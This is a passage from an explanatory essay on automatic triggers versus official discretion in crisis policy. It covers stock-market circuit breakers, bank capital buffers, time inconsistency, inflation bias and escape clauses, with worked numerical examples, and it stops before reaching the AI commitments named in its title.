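# Automatic triggers versus discretion in financial crisis policy and in commitments to act on AI

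## What automatic triggers and discretion are

Governments and regulators prepare for financial crises in two broad ways. They can set an automatic trigger, which starts a response fixed in advance when some measured quantity crosses a stated threshold. Or they can let an official decide when and how much to act, which economists call discretion. Economists have disagreed over this choice since at least the 1930s. The same choice has recently come up in AI, as companies and governments promise to take precautions once AI systems reach a set level of capability.

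Both arrangements were at work in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On Monday 16 March, share trading across the United States stopped one second after the opening because the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had fallen 7% from its Friday close. The exchanges' rules require a halt at that point (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021), so trading stopped without any official considering that morning whether to stop it.

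Bank regulators had a different kind of tool, the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB). This is extra capital that they can require banks to hold in good times and can release in bad ones, but they have to decide to release it. When the pandemic began, eight of the 27 member jurisdictions of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had a buffer above zero or had announced one, according to the BIS's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*. Six of the eight released it in full, one cut it and one left it unchanged. The other nineteen had no buffer to release, though some relaxed other requirements.

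Bank capital is the funding a bank has from its owners, through issued shares and retained profits, rather than from depositors and other lenders. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020) describes it as a cushion, because losses on the bank's assets reduce it before they reach anyone the bank owes money to. The capital ratio is that capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $12 of capital and $100 of these risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%. If regulators lower the required ratio from 11% to 9%, the bank can lose more, or lend more, before it breaks the rules.

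### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a response fixed in advance that starts when an indicator crosses a stated threshold. Someone has to choose each of its five parts. The circuit breaker, the rule behind the halt of 16 March, is a convenient example.

The market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) uses the S&P 500 as its indicator, the quantity that determines when it halts trading. A data processor compares the index every second with the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, considered other indices and traded products such as index futures. It kept the S&P 500 partly because a temporary surge of orders can push the price of a single product away from the value of its underlying shares and trigger an unnecessary halt.

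The thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, according to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Until 1998 the exchanges set their thresholds in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 companies. A 350-point fall was about 5.4% of the index when the exchanges proposed that threshold, but only 4.54% in October 1997. The index had risen in between, which made the rule tighter without anyone deciding to change it.

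A fall of 7% or 13% halts all trading in shares and share options for at least 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall that reaches the highest threshold halts trading for the rest of the day.

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, override the rule in an emergency. The SEC can issue an order suspending or changing trading requirements, including those in the exchanges' own rules. The order lapses after 10 business days unless the SEC finds that the emergency continues, and after 30 calendar days in any case. The President can end it sooner.

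### From automatic response to full discretion

Crisis measures differ in how much they leave to be decided on the day, and it helps to place them on a scale.

The most automatic responses have no threshold. When people earn less they pay less income tax, and the fall in their payments grows with the fall in their incomes. The economist Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, wanted to run all of American stabilization policy this way. Tax rates and the terms of unemployment relief would stay the same in booms and slumps. A deeper slump would automatically produce a larger budget deficit, and the government would cover the deficit by creating money. Officials would still have some discretion, because tax rates depended on their estimate of national income at reasonably full employment, but Friedman thought they would need to make this estimate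 only every five or ten years.

A threshold trigger is also automatic, but it takes effect all at once. A 7% fall in the market halts all trading, while a 6.9% fall does not. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed the same design for government support in recessions, with payments that would start once the unemployment rate had risen by a set amount.

Under guided discretion, officials start from a setting produced by a formula and may depart from it. Many countries set the CCyB in roughly this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes regulators who derive a figure from risk indicators, past bank losses or stress tests (simulations of how banks would fare in a severe downturn) and then adjust it by expert judgement. The Bank of England, for example, treats its stress-test results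 as important information but does not apply them mechanically.

Under full discretion, policymakers decide what to do without a preset formula. In spring 2020, for example, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, choosing the amount and the start and end dates itself. The supplement stopped at the end of July, when Congress failed to extend it, although tens of millions of people were still claiming benefits.

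Real systems mix these arrangements, sometimes within one rulebook. A bank whose capital drops into its regulatory buffers faces automatic limits on dividends and other payouts, which tighten as its capital falls further. In 2020, BIS reports, regulators restricted payouts while banks still held far more capital than the level at which the automatic limits begin.

### Three delays

Much of the case for automatic responses concerns delay. Friedman divided the delay between a disturbance and its relief into three parts: from the need for action to recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects.

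EconoFact's *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in Fighting Recessions* (2020) points out that recessions are often announced months after they begin. Policymakers with good enough forecasts could in principle avoid this recognition delay by acting before a recession began, but Friedman thought the record of forecasters ruled that out. An income tax has no recognition delay because it works without anyone having to identify a recession. A threshold trigger falls in between and is only as quick as its indicator. The S&P 500 updates every second, whereas unemployment figures come out monthly.

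The delay between recognising a problem and acting on it includes the time to decide and the time to carry out the decision. Deciding in advance removes only the first. Friedman observed that even if legislators had already settled which taxes to change, the authorities would still have to print forms, inform taxpayers and give employers time to adjust. In 2020, ordinary unemployment insurance in the United States paid out as people lost their jobs, but the states needed several weeks to build systems for the new programmes that Congress had added. EconoFact argues that the states could have had the software and training ready if the law had specified years earlier when such programmes would start. This argument for automatic rules does not depend on the quality of anyone's judgement.

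The delay can also differ between raising a requirement and lowering it. Regulators who raise the CCyB give banks up to 12 months to comply, while a cut takes effect immediately.

Making a response automatic does little to shorten the time between action and effect. Friedman suspected that the measures quickest to launch were the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds in an afternoon, but the purchase affects spending only through interest rates and the assets people hold. Public works take far longer to start but then employ people immediately. He concluded that the total delay was longer for discretionary changes in taxes or money than for automatic responses, but he was less sure about public spending and called much of the analysis conjectural. He also conceded that if effects took long enough to arrive, and varied enough, automatic deficits might stimulate an economy that had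 already recovered. He claimed only that discretionary measures would probably do this more often.

### False alarms and missed crises

A fast response is worth little if it comes at the wrong time. A trigger can give a false alarm if the indicator crosses the threshold when there is no crisis, or miss a crisis if the indicator doesn't cross it.

In this invented example, a stock market has had 20 days of sharp falls. On five of those days the market was close to breaking down, with falls of 6%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 16%. The other 15 days were harmless: six had falls of 4%, five of 6%, three of 8% and one of 11%. The table shows how four different thresholds would have performed.

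| Threshold | Halts | Crises caught | False alarms | Missed crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 7% | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

No threshold gets every day right, because one harmless fall was larger than three of the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds missed crises, so the best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a missed crisis does as much damage as three false alarms, the 7% threshold leads to the least damage, at 4 + 3 = 7 units, against 9 at the 5% threshold and 1 + 9 = 10 at the 10% threshold. If a missed crisis does more damage than five false alarms, the 5% threshold is best, despite its nine false alarms. Only an indicator that better separates dangerous days from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

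American exchanges have made both errors. On 27 October 1997, the circuit breaker halted trading twice, and the second halt closed the market for the day with the Dow down about 7%. SEC staff later noted that the index had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 days since 1945, and they found little sign of the shortage of buyers and sellers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. On 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% within minutes and trading continued. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped it, because the rule excluded halts at the lowest threshold after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. Prices rebounded so fast that it is debatable whether a halt would have helped, but the exchanges treated the episode as a miss and lowered the threshold to 7%.

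Officials with discretion face the same trade-off. An official who waits for stronger evidence has in effect raised the threshold without writing it down. But discretion also lets them use facts that the indicator leaves out.

### Automatic and binding

People arguing about rules and discretion often treat two separate questions as one: whether a response starts without a decision, and whether the authority has to keep the arrangement when it no longer wants to. Answering yes to one does not determine the answer to the other.

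Unemployment insurance is automatic, but Congress can change it by ordinary legislation. Friedman saw a similar weakness in his own scheme. He worried that open money creation might encourage irresponsible governments and that his budget principle might be too weak to restrain them.

People can also carry out an automatic trigger by hand. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, does not receive the data feed that carries the halt message. In March 2020 its staff heard of each halt on a conference call and manually halted futures trading about a minute later, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. The procedure did not leave it to them to judge whether halting was wise. Friedman described a similar arrangement for monetary policy. He preferred to abolish the central bank's powers, but he wrote that a bank that kept them all could reproduce his automatic system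 by adopting a rule to create money only when the government ran a deficit, and only by the amount of the deficit.

How firmly a rule binds depends on who can undo it and how quickly. The exchanges have needed the SEC's approval to change the circuit breaker, so they cannot drop it on their own during a sell-off. The CCyB binds much less firmly, since the regulator that sets it can also change it. Even so, the Reserve Bank of Australia points out that releasing the buffer may achieve little unless regulators commit to keeping it low for some time afterwards. If banks expect to have to rebuild their capital soon, they have little reason to let it run down and will be slower to lend.

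## Time inconsistency and the case for binding rules

Economists first argued for binding officials to rules because they distrusted the officials and doubted how much anyone knew about the economy. In the 1970s, economists made a different argument that applies even to officials who are competent, well informed and public-spirited.

### Distrust and ignorance

Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the older case for rules in 1936, writing that a free economy needed "definite, stable, legislative rules of the game as to money" (quoted in Fischer, *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, 1988). He considered a rule holding the quantity of money constant but preferred, at least for an interim period, one requiring the central bank to keep the price level stable, because the speed at which people spend money can change sharply. The Chicago economists also wanted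 rules to reduce political pressure on the authorities, according to George Tavlas's *A Reconsideration of the Doctrinal Foundations of Monetary Policy Rules* (2021).

Friedman's 1948 scheme, with its automatic deficits, belongs to the same tradition. Ten years later he proposed to a committee of Congress a simpler rule, that the money supply should grow at a steady rate (Dellas and Tavlas, 2016). Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, give his figure as 3% to 5% a year and note that he cared more about the constraint than about the number. His historical research had persuaded him that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had often made the economy less stable. He also thought a rule would help the bank resist political pressure, give the public a standard to judge it by, and let firms know what to expect. Fischer accepts only the point about political pressure, and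 adds that shielding a central bank from politics fits poorly with a preference for democratic decisions.

Fischer also points out a gap in the argument. If a rule would stabilise the economy, officials with discretion can follow it and still drop it when circumstances change. On this reasoning, a rule helps only when officials would otherwise choose badly.

### The flood plain

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) argued against discretion without claiming that policymakers "are stupid or evil". They assumed that policymakers know exactly how their measures work and want what the public wants, and concluded that such policymakers still do worse with discretion than with a rule.

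Their simplest example concerns houses on land that floods. To use invented figures, suppose that a group of families would gain 4 units by living on a flood plain instead of elsewhere. Floods would then cost them 10 units, unless the government built levees, which would prevent all the damage and cost taxpayers 6.

Before anyone builds a house, the government compares three outcomes. Houses with levees give society 4 − 6 = −2, houses without levees give 4 − 10 = −6, and an empty flood plain gives 0. The empty flood plain is best, so the government announces that it will build no levees. Families who believe the announcement expect to lose 6 by moving in, so they stay away.

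Now suppose that they build anyway. An empty flood plain is no longer an option, so the government must either spend 6 on levees or accept 10 units of damage. A government that cares about its citizens spends the 6. The families can predict this before they build. They expect to gain 4 while taxpayers pay for the levees, so they build, and society has a net loss of 2.

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, nobody makes a mistake or acts from bad motives. The government would still have done better if it had been unable to build levees. No one would then have built on the plain, so no houses would have needed protection. A single house might not justify a levee, so one family could not force the government to build one. Each settler counts on others building too.

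Economists call this problem time inconsistency because the best policy to promise today is not the one the policymaker will want to carry out later. They use the word "consistent" in different ways. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date, taking past decisions as given, so in their terms building the levees is the consistent policy, though an inferior one. Buol and Vaughan use the term in the opposite way and call a bailout of flood victims time-inconsistent.

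The general proof needs only two periods. Policy in the second period affects welfare directly and through what people do in the first period because they expect it. A planner who sets policy for both periods at the start counts both effects, but an official who chooses in the second period counts only the direct effect, because by then people have already acted. The two choices agree only if expected policy does not change what people do, or if the change makes no difference to welfare.

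Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains how the change can matter to welfare when everyone seems to want the same thing. This requires that people ignore some effect of their actions on others. The families on the flood plain ignore the 6 units that taxpayers spend on levees. If the government could charge the families for the levees, they would stay away without any promise from anyone, because they would pay 6 to gain 4.

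Patents raise the same problem, but with a reward instead of a threat. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. But if inventors expected the government to allow copying, they would have little reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott observed that few people would seriously propose deciding patent protection this way, yet the standard advice on inflation and unemployment was to do whatever looked best in the current situation.

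### Why discretion produces inflation

Kydland and Prescott sketched a model of that case, and Barro and Gordon (1981) developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. A simplified version of the model keeps the same reasoning.

Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be, so they have to forecast it. Call actual inflation π, and let x be the surprise, meaning actual inflation minus expected inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more. Society's loss is

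L = π² + λ(x − k)²

The first term is the cost of inflation, and the second, weighted by λ, is the cost of having too few people in work. k is the surprise that would bring employment up to the level the policymaker wants. Barro and Gordon assume this level is higher than the one the economy reaches by itself, because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society. The policymaker has no private agenda and tries to minimize L.

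By the time the policymaker chooses π, expected inflation has become a fixed number, πᵉ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ)

Firms and workers also know this formula, so they will settle only on a forecast that the policymaker will then make true. Setting πᵉ = π in the formula gives π = λk.

With λ = 1 and k = 2, the policymaker chooses 1% inflation if people expect none and 1.5% if they expect 1%. Forecast and outcome match only at 2%.

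| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker surprises a trusting public | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Binding rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Discretion, and the public understands it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Discretion produces twice the loss of the rule without raising employment. The extra inflation, λk, is called the inflation bias. The bias grows if the policymaker cares more about employment. With λ = 2, inflation is 4% and employment is unchanged. The loss is smallest when the policymaker deceives people who trust it to deliver zero inflation, but a public that understands the policymaker's incentives will not keep expecting zero inflation.

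The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) presents this as an explanation of the 1970s, when inflation stayed high in many countries although governments kept promising to bring it down. American inflation averaged 5.2% a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0% over roughly the next quarter-century, according to *Time Consistency*, a primer on the economics blog Money and Banking. The fall fits the theory, since central banks had by then committed more firmly to stable prices, but it also fits other explanations. Stokey suggests that the inflation of the 1970s may have resulted from well-intentioned but misguided policy, in which case central banks needed better economics more than they needed commitment.

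### Whether people act on the policy they expect

The flood plain and the inflation model share three premises:

1. People act today on the policy they expect tomorrow.
2. Once they have acted, the policymaker gains by departing from the policy that was best to promise.
3. Nothing short of a binding rule restrains the policymaker.

If all three hold, even a good policymaker does better with tied hands. Each can fail, though, and they fail in different places.

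Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how officials will respond to events, even if their expectations are inaccurate. The two conceded that economists still disagreed about how rational forecasts were. To see how much expectations could matter, they simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for business investment. Each round, the government chose the best policy given how firms had last behaved, and firms then changed their behaviour in response. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, ending up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with every round. Both results came from a model with assumed parameters, so they show that such harm is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

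There is some evidence that people's forecasts depend on how a central bank behaves. Money and Banking compares oil prices with a survey of expected inflation over the coming year. In the 1970s expectations jumped when oil prices did, but after 1990 they hardly moved when oil prices swung widely. This fits the idea that people had come to believe the central bank would hold inflation down, though the comparison can't establish that this belief was the cause.

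A binding rule can do damage when people pay no attention to future policy. Suppose the families on the flood plain have never thought about levees and will build in any case. A government bound not to protect them then gets the outcome worth −6 instead of the one worth −2. The case for commitment on the flood plain therefore depends on the threat of no protection keeping people away.

### Whether the policymaker feels the temptation

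In the inflation model, the bias comes entirely from k. If the policymaker is satisfied with the employment level the economy reaches without surprises, k is zero, and so is inflation under discretion.

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that real central bankers are not tempted to spring inflation on the public. He reported that he had not felt the temptation himself or seen it in his colleagues. His testimony is useful because he knew the theory well. But he served in the 1990s, at a central bank that had considerable independence and had recently brought inflation down. His experience may show only that such a bank can be free of the temptation, not that central banks never faced it.

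In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum raised a different objection, that a central bank without any means of binding itself need not give in. It can keep its average rate of money creation low and still respond to booms and slumps, because these are separate choices. A bank that understands the table above can see that giving in every year brings a loss of 8, while refusing brings a loss of 4. McCallum is right that nothing forces the bank to give in. Still, in any year when the public expects no inflation, giving in would cut its loss from 4 to 2, so it will hold out only if something outweighs that gain.

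The temptation to break the promise is much harder to deny in the flood plain example. Few governments would let houses wash away to discourage future building. For the same reason, Money and Banking doubts that a law against bank bailouts would survive a crisis. The premise seems strongest where keeping the promise means letting people suffer a loss that the government could prevent, and weaker where it means only passing up a temporary boom.

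### Reputation

If a policymaker breaks a promise, the public may not believe the next one. In the inflation example, surprising a trusting public reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2. If the public then expects the discretionary outcome for one year before trusting the policymaker again, next year's loss rises from 4 to 8. The policymaker gains 2 now and loses 4 a year later, so it has reason to keep its promise of zero inflation, even without a law, if it counts next year's losses at least half as much as this year's.

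Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that reputation can lower inflation but not to zero. In their version, the benefit of a surprise grows in proportion to its size, which makes cheating more attractive, and a single period of distrust is never enough to deter it at zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate that the policymaker can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate under discretion, where q is the weight on next period's costs relative to this period's. This fraction is about 5% when q = 0.9, and a third when q = 0.5, for a policymaker much more concerned with the present.

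These results depend on how long the public stays distrustful, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to determine this. The mechanism also fails if everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody can punish a promise broken in that period, so nobody believes a promise about it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn.

The public also has to be able to tell whether the policymaker kept the promise. Stokey compares a central bank that promises an exchange rate with one that promises a rate of money growth. Anyone can look up the exchange rate. If people cannot observe money growth directly, they have to infer it from inflation, which also moves for other reasons, so they will sometimes stop trusting a bank that has kept its promise. A promise that people can check can therefore be worth making even when it controls inflation less precisely.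 Kydland and Prescott similarly wanted rules to be simple so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them.

This argument suits monetary policy, where the central bank makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, better than it suits rare disasters. Buol and Vaughan imagine a director of flood policy so well known for honesty that he could help the victims of a once-in-a-millennium flood without encouraging many more people to build in flood-prone areas. A director who has refused relief after several ordinary floods might have that reputation. But a government facing its first great flood in a generation has had no chance to earn it, and its successors will bear most of any damage to its credibility.

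### Delegation and its limits

A government can also hand the decision to someone who feels the temptation less. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, where society has λ = 1, a banker with λ = 0.25 chooses inflation of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5%. Society's loss, measured with its own weights, is then 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, close to the 4 it would get from a binding rule. The banker still has full discretion. Rogoff did not recommend appointing someone who cares only about inflation, because that person would let employment vary too much during large supply shocks.

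Many governments followed the general advice. The Royal Swedish Academy reports that central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, and it cites studies that found lower inflation without higher average unemployment where central banks were more independent. The economists Debelle and Fischer were more cautious, noting that Germany's Bundesbank had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low, even though it had about as much credibility as a central bank could have. That record suggests that credibility alone is not enough to bring inflation down painlessly.

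Delegation also leaves open who will restrain the government. McCallum argued that a contract between a government and its central bank merely relocates the problem, because the government has to enforce the contract and faces the temptation itself. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* makes the opposite objection, that economists worried so much about inflation that they ignored the risks of giving central bankers so much latitude. Both objections have merit, but neither makes delegation useless. Dismissing a central banker or rewriting the bank's mandate takes time and attracts attention, so a temptation that lasts a few months may pass before the government can act on it.

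Kydland and Prescott similarly relied on delay. They suggested that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years, leaving little room for spur-of-the-moment decisions, but they allowed faster changes in an emergency. That exception does little harm to a rule about ordinary inflation, but it could remove most of the restraint from a rule about crises, because officials usually most want to abandon such a rule during an emergency.

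Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. Fischer recounts that in several later crises the Bank lent freely and exceeded the limit, and Parliament typically excused it afterwards. People who had watched a few of these episodes had good reason to expect that the Bank would break the limit in the next crisis and be excused again.

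### Other reasons for broken promises

Governments fail to carry out their plans for many reasons, most of which are not time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense. The appropriate remedy depends on which reason applies.

Procrastination looks the most similar to Kydland and Prescott's problem, but it has a different cause. Suppose that repairing an old levee costs 6 this year and saves 10 next year, and that officials give costs and benefits after the present year half weight. Repairing now costs 6 for a benefit they value at 5, so they wait. They plan to repair it next year, because from today's standpoint that costs 3 and saves 5. When next year comes, the comparison is 6 against 5 again, and they wait again. The Royal Swedish Academy traces the study of such cases to the economist Robert Strotz in 1956 and notes that the inconsistency comes from preferences that change over time.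 Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, by contrast, has stable preferences and takes the whole future into account. The levee goes unrepaired even if nobody outside the government has any expectations about it. A deadline that officials cannot move would therefore help even if it did not influence anyone else's behaviour.

A policymaker who gives in to lobbying pursues someone else's interest. Landowners might press for a levee around empty fields because it would add 4 units to the value of their land, even though it would cost taxpayers 6. This levee is a bad idea for the public both before and after the decision. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest policy blunders came from this kind of pressure or from incompetence, rather than from the problem Kydland and Prescott described. She sees this as a reason to revive Friedman's argument for rules that are hard to change, since they also limit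 what a bad government can do. A rule protects the public less if the same landowners help write it.

New information can justify breaking a promise. If engineers discover a way to build the levees for 3 units instead of 6, houses on the flood plain become worth having, with a net benefit of 4 − 3 = 1. A government that had sworn never to build levees should now build them. One test is whether the policymaker would have accepted the exception when making the promise. A government that wanted to keep the plain empty would have accepted "unless levees become cheap" but not "unless people build houses", because the second exception would have defeated the promise's purpose.

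Rivalry arises when several governments or firms each do better by moving first, even though all would prefer that nobody moved. Money and Banking mentions American companies that transferred patents and other intellectual property abroad to pay lower taxes. If two countries both tax profits at 25%, either could draw companies away from the other by cutting its rate to 20%, but if both cut, both collect less. Each government may know this from the start and never change its mind. If only one binds itself to 25%, it loses companies to the other, so the commitment has to cover both.

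## When flexibility is worth more than commitment

In the inflation model of the last section, nothing happens between the wage bargain and the policymaker's choice of inflation. The policymaker has no news to respond to, so discretion can only do harm. A fair comparison needs a model with shocks, like the one Flood and Isard (1988) used in *Monetary Policy Strategies* to compare the two arrangements. A simplified version keeps the notation used so far.

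Firms and workers still settle wages first. Then something happens that they did not foresee, such as a jump in the oil price or a market panic, and the policymaker sees it before choosing inflation. Let u be the extra surprise inflation that would undo the event's effect on employment. It is positive in a slump, negative in a boom and zero on average. Society's loss becomes

L = π² + λ(x − k − u)²

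Under a rule of zero inflation, the whole shock hits employment. The expected loss is λ(k² + σ²), where σ², the variance of the shock, is the average value of u². A policymaker with discretion chooses

π = λk + λu/(1 + λ)

Here λk is the familiar inflation bias, and λu/(1 + λ) is the response to the shock, which offsets half of it when λ = 1. The expected loss is λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ). The rule therefore does better only if

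k² > σ²/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and k = 2, the expected loss is 4 + σ² under the rule and 8 + σ²/2 under discretion. Both equal 12 when σ² = 8, and discretion is better only when the variance of shocks is larger than that. A policymaker who cares more about employment (a higher λ) responds more fully to shocks, but this favours the rule, because the harm from the inflation bias grows faster than the benefit of responding.

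### Rare and unfamiliar crises

Extreme events matter a lot in this comparison because shocks are squared in the variance. Suppose 49 years out of 50 have no shock and the fiftieth has one of size 20, equally likely to be a boom or a slump. The variance is 400/50 = 8, the break-even value. In an ordinary year the loss is 4 under the rule and 8 under discretion. In the crisis year it averages 404 under the rule and 208 under discretion. Average losses over the 50 years are equal, because the rule's advantage of 4 in each of the 49 ordinary years adds up to 196, which is also discretion's average advantage in the crisis year.

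A rule can look better for decades and still be the worse choice. If crises of this size come once in 25 years, the variance is 16 and discretion is better, but if they come once a century, the variance is 4 and the rule is better. A country that has had one such crisis in living memory can hardly tell which case it is in. Flood and Isard expected people to dispute the figures, and thought one could reasonably argue that such shocks have no finite variance.

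Unfamiliarity also weakens the case for discretion, because the model assumes that the policymaker reads the shock correctly. Flood and Isard recall that nobody perfectly understood the oil shocks of the 1970s at the time, or could confidently predict the effects of different monetary responses. Suppose officials take their reading of the shock at face value, but it contains an independent error with variance ν². With λ = 1, the error raises the expected loss under discretion by ν²/2. Discretion is then worth having only if σ² exceeds 8 + ν², so large shocks favour it only if officials can gauge them at least roughly.

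### Escape clauses

A better rule than zero inflation would require inflation of λu/(1 + λ) after each shock, with no bias added. In the fifty-year example, its average loss is 8 a year, against 12 for both zero inflation and discretion. But such a rule is hard to write. Flood and Isard thought that authorities could codify their responses to events that recur, but not to wars, market panics and other events they have seldom experienced. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, people already broadly agreed on how a central bank should respond, but nobody could say with much confidence how much money to leave in the financial system once prices had settled.

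Flood and Isard proposed combining a simple rule with an escape clause, which lets the policymaker set the rule aside in unusual circumstances but penalizes the policymaker for doing so. They suggested penalties such as a smaller bonus or prolonged testimony before Congress. In the fifty-year example, breaking a trusted promise of zero inflation reduces the loss by 2 in an ordinary year and by at least 162 in a crisis. A personal penalty of 10 units would therefore deter breaches in ordinary years but not in crises. The average loss would be 8.04 a year, almost as low as under the ideal rule.

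If there were no penalty for escaping the commitment, the policymaker would do so in every ordinary year to get the gain of 2. Firms and workers would foresee this and expect 2% inflation, and the outcome would be the same as under discretion.

The penalty also has to fall on the policymaker personally. Obstfeld (1991) argues in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that costs shared by all of society cannot by themselves produce the right choices, and suggests a salary cut paid into the government's budget as a better penalty. A government can get a similar effect by appointing an inflation-averse central banker whom it can dismiss at some cost to itself. Dismissal isn't worth that cost in ordinary years, but it would be after an extreme shock, so the banker then does more for employment than they would like in order to keep the job.

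An escape clause affects people even in years when the policymaker doesn't use it. If the policymaker keeps the rule with probability q, and booms and slumps are equally likely to lead to an escape, people expect inflation of λk(1 − q)/(1 + λq). With the usual values of λ and k, that is 0.02% for an escape every fifty years, 0.22% for one every five years and 0.67% for one every other year. People build this expected inflation into wages, so when the policymaker keeps inflation at zero, labour is slightly too expensive and employment falls further below the target.

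People's expectations can even cause the policymaker to break the rule. Suppose the penalty is 5 instead of 10, and people expect the policymaker to break the rule every year, so they agree on wages that assume 2% inflation. In an ordinary year, the loss from keeping inflation at zero is then (2 + 2)² = 16, while the loss from giving in is 8 before the penalty. Giving in reduces the loss by 8, which is more than the penalty of 5, so the policymaker breaks the rule, as people expected. If they had trusted the rule, the same penalty would have been enough to make the policymaker keep it.

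Raising the penalty to 10 solves the problem only because the example has no shocks between zero and 20. Obstfeld studied fixed exchange rates with shocks of every size. In one of his numerical cases, the same penalty can lead to two outcomes. The government devalues in 13.5% of periods and does better than under a permanently fixed rate, or it devalues in 44.6% of periods and does worse. He thought choosing a penalty to avoid the bad outcome would take more detailed knowledge of the economy than anyone has.

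An escape clause works better if everyone can see whether its conditions hold. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) discusses an interpretation of the gold standard as a rule with exceptions for wars and financial panics. A government could not easily invent a war to justify printing money. By contrast, the systemic risk exception in US law on failing banks requires officials to judge how far a failure would spread.

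### What only the central bank knows

Policymakers often know things that the public cannot check. A central bank that wants more inflation can then claim that the economy needs it, whether or not that is true. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004) worked out how much discretion to allow such a bank, meaning everyday freedom to act on private information. They do not consider opt-out clauses for rare events, which they say everyone accepts.

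In their model, a bank with no private information should have no discretion, because society can write down the best response to what everyone can see. If the bank does have private information, the best arrangement under their assumptions is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any inflation rate up to the cap. Low rates need no restriction because the bank is tempted only to allow too much inflation.

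In the model, a more elaborate scheme, such as punishing a central bank that reports bad shocks too often, does no better when the distribution of shocks meets a regularity condition. The bank wants what society wants, apart from the temptation to surprise people, so any future punishment also hurts the public, and under that condition the harm outweighs the benefit. The paper also gives examples in which the condition fails and past reports should matter.

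The table applies their result to the model above, with λ = 1, k = 2 and shocks equally likely to fall anywhere in the stated range.

| Range of shocks | Loss under zero inflation | Loss under full discretion | Best cap on inflation | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 0% | 5.3 |
| −3.6 to 3.6 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 0.6% | 7.6 |
| −9 to 9 | 31.0 | 21.5 | 3% | 20.0 |

When shocks are smallest, the cap leaves the bank no useful freedom. When they are largest, the cap restrains the bank in one year out of three, and people expect inflation to average 1%, compared with 2% under full discretion.

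Those are the years with the worst slumps, so a cap is tightest when an escape clause gives the policymaker more room. The two differ because the public can recognise a war or a market collapse but has to take the bank's word for a private forecast. A central bank could have both, with a cap for ordinary years and an exception for events that everyone can observe.

### Waiting to commit

A heavy penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise more believable, but it also makes governments wary of promising. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, consider such penalties a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

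Haubrich and Ritter (1992), in *Commitment as Irreversible Investment*, argue that it can be sensible for a government to delay committing to a rule, even when the rule would be better on average, because it can still commit later but cannot easily undo a commitment. The choice resembles a firm's decision to build a factory, where waiting for new information has value.

Their example is a bank regulator who can commit to refusing bailouts or can rescue failed banks. Refusing works well in a good year but leads to a financial panic in a bad one. The regulator's payoffs are:

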